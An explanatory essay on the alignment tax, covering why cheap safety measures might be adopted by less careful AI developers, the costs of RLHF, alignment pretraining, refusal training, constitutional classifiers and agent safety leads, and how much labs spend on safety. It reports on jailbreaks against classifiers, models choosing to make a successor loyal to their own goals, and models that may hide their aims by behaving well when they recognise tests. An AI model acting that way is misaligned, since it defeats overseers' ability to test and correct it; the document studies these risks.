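# Lowering the alignment tax so that less careful AI developers adopt safety measures

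## What the alignment tax is and the argument for lowering it

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the extra money, computing power and staff time needed to build a safe AI system rather than an unsafe equivalent, plus any delay or lost performance. Some researchers hope to reduce the danger from AI by lowering this tax. If safety measures are effective, free to use and low in tax, even developers who care little about safety may choose to adopt them.

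Safety can add costs at every stage of building and running a model. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, its parameters or "weights", until its outputs fit a large body of data, and a developer may have to filter that data. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of further training that shapes an existing model for some purpose, such as following instructions or refusing dangerous requests, and the developer may have to pay people to rate answers. Inference is running the finished model to produce an answer, and the developer may have to run a second model to check the first one's output. Open weights are parameters that a developer publishes, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model.

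### What counts as part of the tax

The alignment researcher Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, distinguishes three types of alignment tax. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned version of the model. A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work, including researchers' time, compute and payment for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having one aligned well enough to release. A method can have a low tax of one type and a high tax of another. For example, it might leave a model's abilities unchanged but delay its launch by two months, which in a close race could hurt the developer more than a slightly worse product.

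Technical papers often use the term more narrowly, for lost performance alone. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a difference between two test scores:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

Here $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the model before safety training, $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the model after it, and $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests. A model that scores 80 before and 77 after has a tax of 3 points. This is easy to measure, but it leaves out most of what a manager would worry about. A method that occupies thirty specialists for a year but doesn't lower the score has a tax of zero by this definition. The broad sense is the useful one for judging who will adopt a safety measure.

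The tax could lie anywhere between two extremes. With no tax, the safe system is as good, as cheap and as quick to build as the unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to build the unsafe one. With the maximum tax, making the system safe destroys everything useful about it, so the choice is between unsafe AI and no AI. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an example close to the maximum. AI systems at the level of 2010 cannot cause a catastrophe, so a rule against building anything better would be safe. But it would also mean giving up nearly everything that people now want from AI, and many developers would ignore it. The paper also notes that provably safe systems may perform too poorly for anyone to use them.

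### Paying the tax and reducing it

The earliest use of *alignment tax* that Wiktionary cites is from "Current work in AI alignment", a talk the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave in August 2019 at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco. Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment." He credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher who had argued in 2017 that aligning an advanced AI adds significant development time. Christiano's version was broader, covering the tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and having one that is competent.

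Christiano defines "alignment" narrowly. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, he described an aligned system as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. Such a system may still fail through incompetence or serve an operator with bad aims. An *Alignment Newsletter* summary posted under Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* points out that he applies the tax only to alignment. Making AI competent and coping with its effects on society are separate branches of the problem, though the summary says that coping with those effects will probably take extra work too.

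According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax*, Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax. The first is to get developers to accept it, either by persuading them individually or by helping a group coordinate so that its members accept it together. The second is to reduce it through research, in one of two ways. Researchers can improve kinds of AI that are already easy to align until they compete with the rest. A system whose beliefs people can read directly might be a candidate, if it worked as well as an opaque neural network. Or researchers can find ways to align the kinds of AI that developers already use.

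Developers have a familiar excuse for resisting persuasion. Christiano told Filan that when nobody can point to a clear remedy, he expects developers to reply that if they hold back, "someone else will do it even worse than us". Coordination would answer this excuse, but it requires agreement from the developers least inclined to give it. Research can go ahead without anyone's agreement, and once researchers publish a method with a low tax, a developer can adopt it for purely selfish reasons. This is most of the appeal of lowering the tax.

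### Why the least careful developer matters most

A group of developers faces weakest-link risk when the total danger depends mostly on its least careful member. A simple sum shows how this can happen. Suppose that developer $i$ has a probability $p_i$ of causing a catastrophe over some period, and that the developers' chances are independent of one another. The probability of at least one catastrophe is then

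$$R = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

*Safety Cases* (2024) applies the same formula, with equal probabilities, to several AI subsystems within one deployment, and calls it a naive model. The formula can also be applied to developers, but it is a naive model there too.

Suppose that four of five developers are careful and each has a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. The fifth is a laggard, meaning that its safety practice is well below that of the most careful developers, and it has a 10 percent chance. These numbers are illustrative.

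| Case | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 13.5% |
| One careful developer halves its risk | 13.1% |
| All four careful developers halve their risk | 11.8% |
| All four careful developers reduce their risk to zero | 10.0% |
| The laggard halves its risk | 8.7% |
| The laggard matches the others, at 1% | 4.9% |

Halving the risk from the least careful developer removes more risk than eliminating the risk from all the others. It also removes about eleven times as much as halving the risk from a single careful developer. So a safety measure that only careful developers use, however good it is, can remove only the smaller share of the risk that comes from them.

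The most obvious assumption to doubt in this calculation is that developers fail independently. They copy each other's methods and could well fail in the same circumstances. Suppose their failures overlap as much as possible, so that whenever a careful developer causes a catastrophe, the laggard causes one too. The laggard then matters more than it did under independence, because the total risk is equal to its 10 percent. Halving the laggard's risk would lower the total to 5 percent, while halving the risk of the other four would not change it.

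The 10 percent figure is a bigger problem. Poor safety practice is dangerous only when the system is capable, and a careless developer whose models are far behind may pose less risk than a careful one at the frontier. If the laggard's true figure were 0.5 percent, most of the danger would come from the four careful developers, and the case for concentrating on the laggard would fail. The argument therefore holds only if the laggards are both careless and capable enough to do great harm, or soon will be.

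### When a developer adopts a safety measure

Whether a laggard will use a measure depends on what it gains and what it pays. The simplest rule is that a developer adopts a measure when the private benefit $b$, the part of the benefit that the developer itself receives, is at least as large as the cost $c$:

$$b \geq c$$

The rule does not include the external benefit $e$, which falls on everyone else. A test might cost a developer $2 million in staff time and delay, save it $500,000 in later repairs, and spare the rest of the world an expected $20 million of harm. A selfish developer would skip this test even though society as a whole would gain far more than the test costs. If researchers cut the cost to $400,000, the same developer would run the test while remaining just as selfish.

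*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, describes the same gap. A developer that slows down to restrict dangerous capabilities, or to protect its model weights from theft, puts itself at a direct competitive disadvantage, while the benefit goes to society at large. The study calls this a collective-action problem. It notes that other dangerous industries deal with the mismatch through mandatory standards, enforcement, liability and a public that tolerates little risk. Lowering the alignment tax aims to achieve some of the same result without those measures.

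Christiano's two approaches fit into the rule if it allows for a conscience. Let $w$ be the weight that a developer gives to other people's benefit, from 0 for complete indifference to 1 for full concern. The developer then adopts when

$$b + we \geq c$$

Persuasion raises $w$ and research lowers $c$. In the example above, a developer with a $w$ of 0.075 already runs the $2 million test, because 7.5 percent of $20 million covers the $1.5 million shortfall. An indifferent developer will not run it until the cost falls to $500,000. Coordination can also lower $c$, since a delay costs a developer less when its rivals accept the same delay. The tax on the same measure can therefore differ a good deal between developers, and it may be heaviest for one with a competitor close behind.

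Several writers on AI safety assume some version of this rule. Leike writes that alignment taxes hinder the adoption of alignment techniques, and Dung and Mai that a higher tax gives developers a stronger incentive to proceed unsafely. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) concludes that researchers should design methods that fit into developers' existing training process. Its own method adds synthetic text to the existing training data, needs no new algorithm and has only a marginal effect on general abilities. These are arguments about incentives, and they don't show what developers did when the tax on a measure fell. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers some evidence of behaviour. It argues that developers in the US-China race are choosing to minimise the tax, and cites major laboratories that shut down their safety teams. This evidence is suggestive at best, because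 a company can close a team for other reasons or move its members to similar work elsewhere.

The rule is least encouraging when the private benefit is small. If $b$ is zero, an indifferent developer adopts a measure only when the cost is also zero, and even then it has no positive reason to do so. A measure that is free to download still has a cost, because someone has to install, test and maintain it, and it may use compute on every request. Giving a measure away therefore removes only the part of the tax that comes from inventing it.

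The private benefit of a safety measure can also be negative. A safeguard may block the use a developer has in mind, or a test may produce written evidence of a danger that later helps someone sue. That developer would reject the measure even if it were free. Someone would have to pay the developer to adopt it, require the developer to adopt it, or find a version that also improves the product. Such a version has a negative tax, which *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) calls an "alignment subsidy".

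Much therefore depends on which dangers harm the developer itself. In a conversation with Filan, Christiano compares a badly aligned AI to an employee who cares only about the next performance review. Such an employee can still do plenty of valuable work, and when they cheat, the employer can fix the visible problem by judging their results over a longer period. By analogy, developers have good commercial reasons to correct the failures that they and their customers notice. They may have much weaker reasons to look for an underlying fault that has not yet caused any loss, even though such a fault could end in catastrophe.

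### The argument in seven premises

The argument for lowering the alignment tax to influence less careful developers depends on all of the following being true, at least to a useful degree.

1. Researchers can make effective safety measures cheap. A measure that is cheap because it does very little would not help.
2. Developers adopt measures that are cheap. Adoption here means regular use that affects decisions about training or release, so downloading a tool or signing a pledge is not enough.
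3. The developers that adopt the measures can make them work, with the staff and skills they have.
4. The measures stay in place downstream, after other people have obtained the model and begun to modify it.
5. Even hostile developers want the measures. This is more plausible for methods that make a system obey its operator than for methods that stop the operator from misusing it.
6. Adoption lowers total risk. It might not, if developers respond to safer systems by taking bigger risks with them.
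7. Someone will produce the measures, although a product that is free to everyone brings in no sales revenue to pay for the research.

An argument with seven premises can be weak even when each premise seems fairly likely. Someone who gave each premise an 80 percent chance, and treated them as independent, should give only about a 21 percent chance that all seven are true. That is too harsh a test of the strategy, because most of the premises can be true of some developers and measures and false of others. Careless companies might adopt measures with a low alignment tax even if a hostile government never did, and the world would still be safer. How much safer depends on how much of the risk comes from each developer. If the laggard in the five-developer example is the hostile one and refuses every measure, perfect safety at the other four leaves a 10 percent chance of catastrophe.

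## Which safety measures are cheap and which stay expensive

Researchers have made some safety measures very cheap, but only by reducing the kinds of cost that engineering can reach. A measure can cost a developer in five ways:

- training compute, which the developer pays for once, before release
- running cost, the extra compute that every query uses afterwards
- lost performance, when the safer model does worse at ordinary tasks
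- staff and testing time
- delayed or cancelled releases

Engineers can often cut the two compute costs severalfold and can sometimes reduce the loss of performance. Testing time shrinks more slowly, because people have to search for failures that nobody has seen yet. A cancelled release costs the developer whatever the model would have earned. Better engineering doesn't reduce that loss and may increase it, since better models earn more.

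### Training compute

The best-known early figures come from InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human feedback in 2022. Contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers. A second model learned to predict the rankings, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-3's original training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. Training the model to imitate example answers took 4.9 and training it on human rankings took 60, so the feedback training added less than 2 percent to the compute, though it cost more in labor than in compute. Jan Leike, who helped lead the project, estimated that human feedback made up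 5 to 20 percent of the model's total cost, counting engineering, contractors and researchers' effort as well as compute.

Human feedback also lowered the model's scores on some public tests of reading and translation, but OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the new training. Using a larger model also seemed to help. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) reports that Anthropic's small models got worse at a range of standard tests after similar training, but its models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better. At the time, it was reasonable to hope that the loss would disappear as models grew.

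A more recent method moves the safety work earlier, to pretraining, when a language model learns from huge quantities of web text. That text includes many accounts of AI systems that deceive people or seize power. *Alignment Pretraining* tested the hypothesis that a model playing the part of an AI assistant picks up its behaviour from these accounts. The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and varied only the text about AI. For one model, they added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and takes the safe option. These documents imitated news articles, research papers and science fiction.

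The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developer's specification or to the model's own goals. The ordinary model chose the harmful action 45 percent of the time, and the model trained with the added documents did so 9 percent of the time. Because the researchers had written those documents with the same scenarios in mind, they also tried 1,503 questions that had no matching documents. The rate on those fell from 40 to 6 percent, which makes simple memorising an unlikely explanation. Removing text about AI from the training data helped less than adding good examples, reducing the rate on the original scenarios only to 31 percent. The benefit of the added documents remained after the usual fine-tuning. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the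 fine-tuned ordinary model still chose the harmful action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained with the added documents.

Each full training run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. The added documents account for roughly 200 of those hours, based on their share of the tokens. A developer with a finished base model can use even less compute. When the researchers trained an existing model on another billion tokens, half of them synthetic, 15.2 percent of its choices after fine-tuning were harmful, compared with 13.2 percent for the model that saw such documents throughout training. Someone also has to generate the documents, about 7.5 million in this case, but the researchers have released theirs for others to use.

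The average score on seven general tests fell from 49 to 45 percent with documents throughout training, and to 47 percent with documents added late. The researchers call this a minimal safety tax, but a developer that competes on test scores might disagree, because some individual scores fell further. Scores on easy science questions fell from 85 to 74 percent in one version, and scores on a broad test of knowledge fell from 53 to 47 percent in the versions with documents added late. Some of these drops could be due to chance, because each version was trained only once.

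The bigger uncertainty is how much this very cheap method would improve safety in frontier models. The models tested were far behind the frontier, and choosing the safe answer from two options is very different from behaving safely over a long task. The method also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model behave badly in general.

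### Lost performance in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how learning to refuse harmful requests affected such models. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B on 1,000 examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. SafeChain contains long chains of reasoning about safety. Training on eight chips took ten minutes with DirectRefusal and fifteen with SafeChain.

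| Version of the model | Average score on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning model after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Reasoning model after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated the harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training. No developer that sells reasoning models would accept that, even though the compute cost almost nothing. SafeChain lowered reasoning performance by 7 points and removed only half of the harmful answers.

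SafeChain had uneven effects on two other reasoning models. One lost one point on a test of graduate-level science, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. The other lost 8 points, and its harmful answers rose slightly. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety examples reduce performance less when they resemble the text the model already produces, since SafeChain's examples came from a model closely related to the one that lost only one point.

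These were quick experiments with a simple training method, and a large developer could surely do better. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several attempts to reduce the loss. One freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning during safety training, and another uses shorter chains of reasoning in the safety examples. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which covers papers up to June 2025, found that such methods leave only a slight loss. Researchers were still working on the problem in November 2026, when *SAVeR²* (2026) proposed training on moderately difficult examples with rewards that a program can check. So the loss shrinks with effort, but it came back when developers began training models in a new way, and it could come back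 again.

### Running cost

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the clearest success in cutting the cost of a safety measure. They are guard models, which are separate, usually small models that screen another model's inputs or outputs. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples based on a written list of what Claude may and may not help with. They are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, or prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

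According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent, but it added 23.7 percent to compute costs and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38 percent of harmless queries. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated the compute figure from the number of tokens the classifiers would have to process in 1,000 real exchanges. For a company that spends heavily on serving its models, that increase is a serious expense.

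Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the compute needed to screen for jailbreaks. They first built a classifier that reads each answer together with the question, because some jailbreaks disguise the answer so that it looks innocent on its own. This classifier was harder to fool but used 50% more compute. They then put a smaller classifier in front, which read everything and passed only about a tenth of the traffic to the larger one.

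Finally, they replaced the smaller classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers Claude has already computed while writing its answer. For a typical mid-sized model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The table compares the versions, with compute shown relative to the older design.

| System | Compute | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
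|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier in front | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe in front | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says running the final system takes about 1 percent of compute, which fits the drop to 3.5 percent of the older figure. It compares the new refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the original 0.38 percent, but the older design, as tested here, had a rate of only 0.073 percent. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from other changes, such as how strict the settings were. The version without a probe also refused slightly less than the final one.

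Testing still took a lot of work. People spent about 1,700 hours trying to break the final system and found one serious weakness. Another developer could copy the published design, but a probe works only for the model it was trained on. The developer would have to train a new probe for each new model and would still have to test the result.

Some running costs do not fall this far. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a computer chip, reports that OpenAI monitors all tool use by customers of its Astra model for signs of misalignment, and that OpenAI acknowledges this takes significant compute. OpenAI also has a system that reasons about whether content is safe. To save compute, it uses small classifiers to choose what that system examines, so the system does not examine anything the classifiers miss.

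### A measure that costs one instruction

Some measures need no training. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor. Either one agent or a team of nine had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

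Across five Claude models, programs written by a single agent caught a share of sepsis cases 24 percentage points higher than programs written by a team. Each agent in a team tended to look after its own part, and none checked whether the finished program would let patients die. Telling the coordinating agent to name another agent as safety lead, with the power to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points. Having the coordinator also write a safety document brought the increase to 32 points.

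More elaborate arrangements did worse. Agents that reviewed each other's work did not reliably become safer, even when instructed to look for safety problems. The simpler measure worked better here because it addressed the cause, which was that no agent took responsibility for the whole.

The finding comes only from Anthropic models, and the lead alone had uneven results on two of the five. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the lead and document together worked best, but on one model they closed only part of the gap. The safety lead costs the developer almost nothing, but because the two goals conflict, a program that catches more sepsis cases generally spends more on treatment, which whoever runs the hospital has to pay for.

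### How common negative taxes are

Training on human feedback is the standard example of a negative alignment tax, where a safety measure also improves the product. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The extra training cost little and made the product much better, and other developers soon copied the method.

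But OpenAI could sell a model that followed instructions. InstructGPT produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but more when asked to be toxic. The commercial benefit overlapped with the safety benefit except when a user wanted something harmful.

The only clear case of a negative tax among the measures in this section is human feedback, and it dates from 2022. SafeChain reported gains in safety and on some reasoning tests, but when Huang and colleagues tried it, their main model's scores fell on all three tests. Late alignment pretraining raised scores on school mathematics by a point or two but lowered the overall average. Constitutional classifiers cost extra money and occasionally annoy customers, so they pay for themselves only if customers or regulators reward the protection.

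This count leaves out some past negative taxes, because people tend to stop calling a measure "safety" once it pays for itself. Developers now treat instruction-following, for example, as an ordinary part of making a model work. There are likely to be fewer negative taxes among the remaining measures, since competing companies would probably have already adopted any that were obviously profitable. Researchers may well discover more, especially where customers can see the failure that a measure prevents, but the evidence so far does not support a plan that needs them to be common.

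### The costs of waiting, withholding and giving up abilities

Hiring more testers makes testing faster, but not instant. Twenty people could split 1,700 hours of attacks and finish in just over two working weeks. If they find a weakness, the developer has to repair it and test again. Some weaknesses also take one person a long time to find. One attack on an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers took 100 hours to discover, so a tester who stopped after two working weeks would have missed it.

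Delaying a model's release for testing can easily cost more than the testing itself. Suppose a new model would earn $5 million a day and its developer holds it back for 30 days. If customers go to a rival in the meantime, the developer loses up to $150 million. Even at $200 an hour, 1,700 hours of testing would cost only $340,000. These figures are illustrative, but the delay would still cost more than the testing if they changed substantially. Making the test cheaper helps very little if the result still takes a month to arrive.

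A developer that withholds a model loses everything the model would have earned. Better safeguards can let the developer release a model that would otherwise be too dangerous, but when the safeguards are not good enough, withholding the model remains expensive.

The hardest case is when a useful ability is itself dangerous. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) imagines an AI system that helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction. The work looks harmless until a new pathogen appears that depends on a closely related interaction. The same skill could then help someone make the pathogen more dangerous. Removing the skill would also remove its medical use. Filtering the pretraining data or blocking certain questions can reduce this loss, but some people with good reasons to ask still lose help. Cunningham and colleagues saw this on a small scale when their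 probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did.

Changes to Anthropic's own policy suggest that a commitment to pause is the first safety measure a developer gives up. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy is a published set of rules on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the original version, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, of February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Firstpost reported that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that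 no company could slow down alone without regulation.

Anthropic continued other safety work. It had published its cheaper classifiers a month earlier, and it kept testing its models and writing long reports on their risks. It gave up the promise that had no obvious limit on its cost. This is what one would expect if developers keep cheap measures and drop those that could make them lose the race.

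A pause by one company does little good if its rivals carry on, so Anthropic may have judged that pausing had a small benefit as well as a high cost. Either way, cheaper classifiers or training methods would not have saved the pledge, though an agreement among rivals might have.

### Whether there is an adequate measure to give away

All of this assumes that careful developers have effective measures to share. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has given reasons to doubt it. Anthropic argued in an August 2026 report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded for METR in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they thought so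 mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

If the risk is low because models have limited ability, a careful developer can't pass that protection on to less careful ones, and it disappears as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

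The October review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims only that the company's protections are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model has hidden aims that affect its behaviour everywhere.

Großmann objects more generally that for some kinds of system, no procedure can decide in every case whether the system will behave as intended, and that for others the calculation is too hard to be practical. These results are about the worst case, and Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow goals under restricted conditions. Großmann concludes that alignment remains an important form of risk control, though not a complete solution.

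The best defense of the strategy is that a safety measure can be worth giving away even if it isn't adequate. A measure that only halves a risk is very incomplete, but in the five-developer example, halving the laggard's risk cut the total from 13.5 to 8.7 percent.

A partial safety measure can protect much better against casual misuse than against persistent attackers. The first constitutional classifiers let through 4.4 percent of jailbreaks, so a single attempt would nearly always fail, but 50 independent attempts at that rate would have about an 89 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer can ban a user who keeps trying, but persistence still clearly weakens the protection.

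The reply is weakest for a model that hides its aims. Such a model could behave well whenever it recognised a test, which would make averages from ordinary tests misleading. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own report that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A less careful developer that adopted the same tests for free would have the same problem, and probably fewer people looking for it.

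## How much developers spend on safety

Even the most careful developers reveal little about how much they devote to safety, and no leading developer appears to regularly publish safety's share of its compute, staff or total spending. Outsiders have looked at published research and staff counts, and the staff counts suggest a few percent. Any such percentage depends heavily on what counts as safety work and what total it is measured against.

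### What counts as safety, and as a share of what

Some spending is hard to classify because it serves both safety and sales. A company could count all or none of the cost of training on human feedback as safety spending. The same goes for protecting model weights from thieves, blocking spammers and checking that a coding agent doesn't delete the wrong files. A company that counts all of this will report a far larger share of its spending as safety than one that counts only research on controlling future systems, even if the two do identical work.

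The choice of total can matter even more. A developer's final training run produces the model it releases. Before that run, the developer pays for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the cost of this earlier work in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources going into AI. They compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax.

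Z.ai and MiniMax had disclosed their spending on research compute when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu then estimated the cost of each final run from the number of operations it needed:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed that training achieves. For example, a run of $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations at 25 percent utilisation would take about 3.4 million chip-hours on the chips in Denain and Wu's estimate, or about $7 million at $2 an hour. Since nobody outside the companies knows the true utilisation or price, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different plausible values.

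| Developer and period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

The MiniMax figure is the least certain. About 40 percent of the company's estimated training cost is for one model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share MiniMax spent on final runs falls to about 12 percent, though that is probably too low because the research total still includes work on those models. Even so, final runs took up less than a quarter of research compute at all three companies.

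Suppose a developer of OpenAI's size spends $50 million a year on compute for safety. The table shows how small or large that can look, depending on the spending it is compared with. The cloud compute figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The figure for all costs comes from Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which cites the writer Ed Zitron's reporting on OpenAI's audited accounts.

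| OpenAI's total | Amount | $50 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs, 2024 | $0.48 billion | 10% |
| Research compute, 2024 | $5 billion | 1% |
| All cloud compute, 2024 | $6.8 billion | 0.7% |
| All cloud compute, 2025 | $16.3 billion | 0.3% |
| All costs, 2025 | $34 billion | 0.15% |

A company that wanted to look careful could report the 10 percent, and a critic could quote the 0.15 percent.

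A fair comparison also has to count the same kinds of work in safety spending as in total spending. InstructGPT's feedback training added less than 2 percent to the compute used to train GPT-3. If final training runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute then, as they did in 2024, the feedback training would have been about 0.2 percent of the research total. That figure is too low because the total includes the experiments behind everything else OpenAI was building, while the safety portion leaves out the experiments that produced the feedback method. Proposals for a minimum share of spending on safety would need a rule for counting such experiments.

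### Published research

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) tried to measure what share of three companies' published research was about safety. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's list of publications, then used a language model to estimate from each title how likely the work was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted a work as safety research if its estimated probability of being about safety was above 50%, and fitted a curve for each company to see how the share changed over time.

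Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company rests mostly on its output around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent publications might rank it equal to OpenAI. But the companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly overlapped, so the ranking is weak evidence.

Readers commenting on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that Finke had not included Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes many of its safety results. Finke agreed that a second version should add it. The omission makes Anthropic's share too low, and it could also explain some of the decline if the company moved more of its safety work to that blog over time. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work that has little to do with frontier language models, which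 makes safety look like a smaller part of its research on those models than it is.

A more serious objection is that all three companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, because competitors would use it. If a company published ten safety papers and kept ninety capability results secret, safety would make up 100 percent of its published research but only 10 percent of the total. Counting titles also gives a short blog post the same weight as a project that took twenty people a year.

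The count is more useful as a measure of how much safety research companies share. Other developers can use a safety method only if its inventors publish it, so a fall in published safety work would matter to them even if companies were spending as much on safety as before. A count used this way should certainly include Anthropic's separate blog.

### Staff

Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) roughly estimates how many people work on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4 percent. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves roughly 170 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined.

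Mentat objects that the count has no definition of safety work, and companies define it differently. A full-time count also misses people who do some safety work alongside another job. If 1,000 other employees each spent a tenth of their time on it, they would add the equivalent of 100 people and raise the share to about 4.3 percent. That is still small, so the broad conclusion would hold even if the count were off by a fairly large amount. The comparison between companies is less certain, though only an unusual definition would make xAI's team look large.

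A developer's share of staff working on safety can also differ from its share of spending on safety. Even assuming that each of OpenAI's 200 safety employees costs $1 million a year, together they would account for only 0.6 percent of the company's 2025 costs. Including the compute they use could raise that share a lot or hardly at all, because a team of 200 might use a few hundred chips or a hundred thousand. OpenAI once made a public promise about how much compute safety work would get.

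### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised that, over the following four years, it would devote to the problem 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date". It also planned to share the results widely and described improving the safety of other companies' models as an important part of the work, so less careful developers stood to benefit if OpenAI kept its promise.

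The team lasted less than a year. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had disbanded it after Sutskever and Leike resigned, and had reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets quarterly and researchers could ask for more in between, but these sources said that senior managers routinely refused the team's requests and that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

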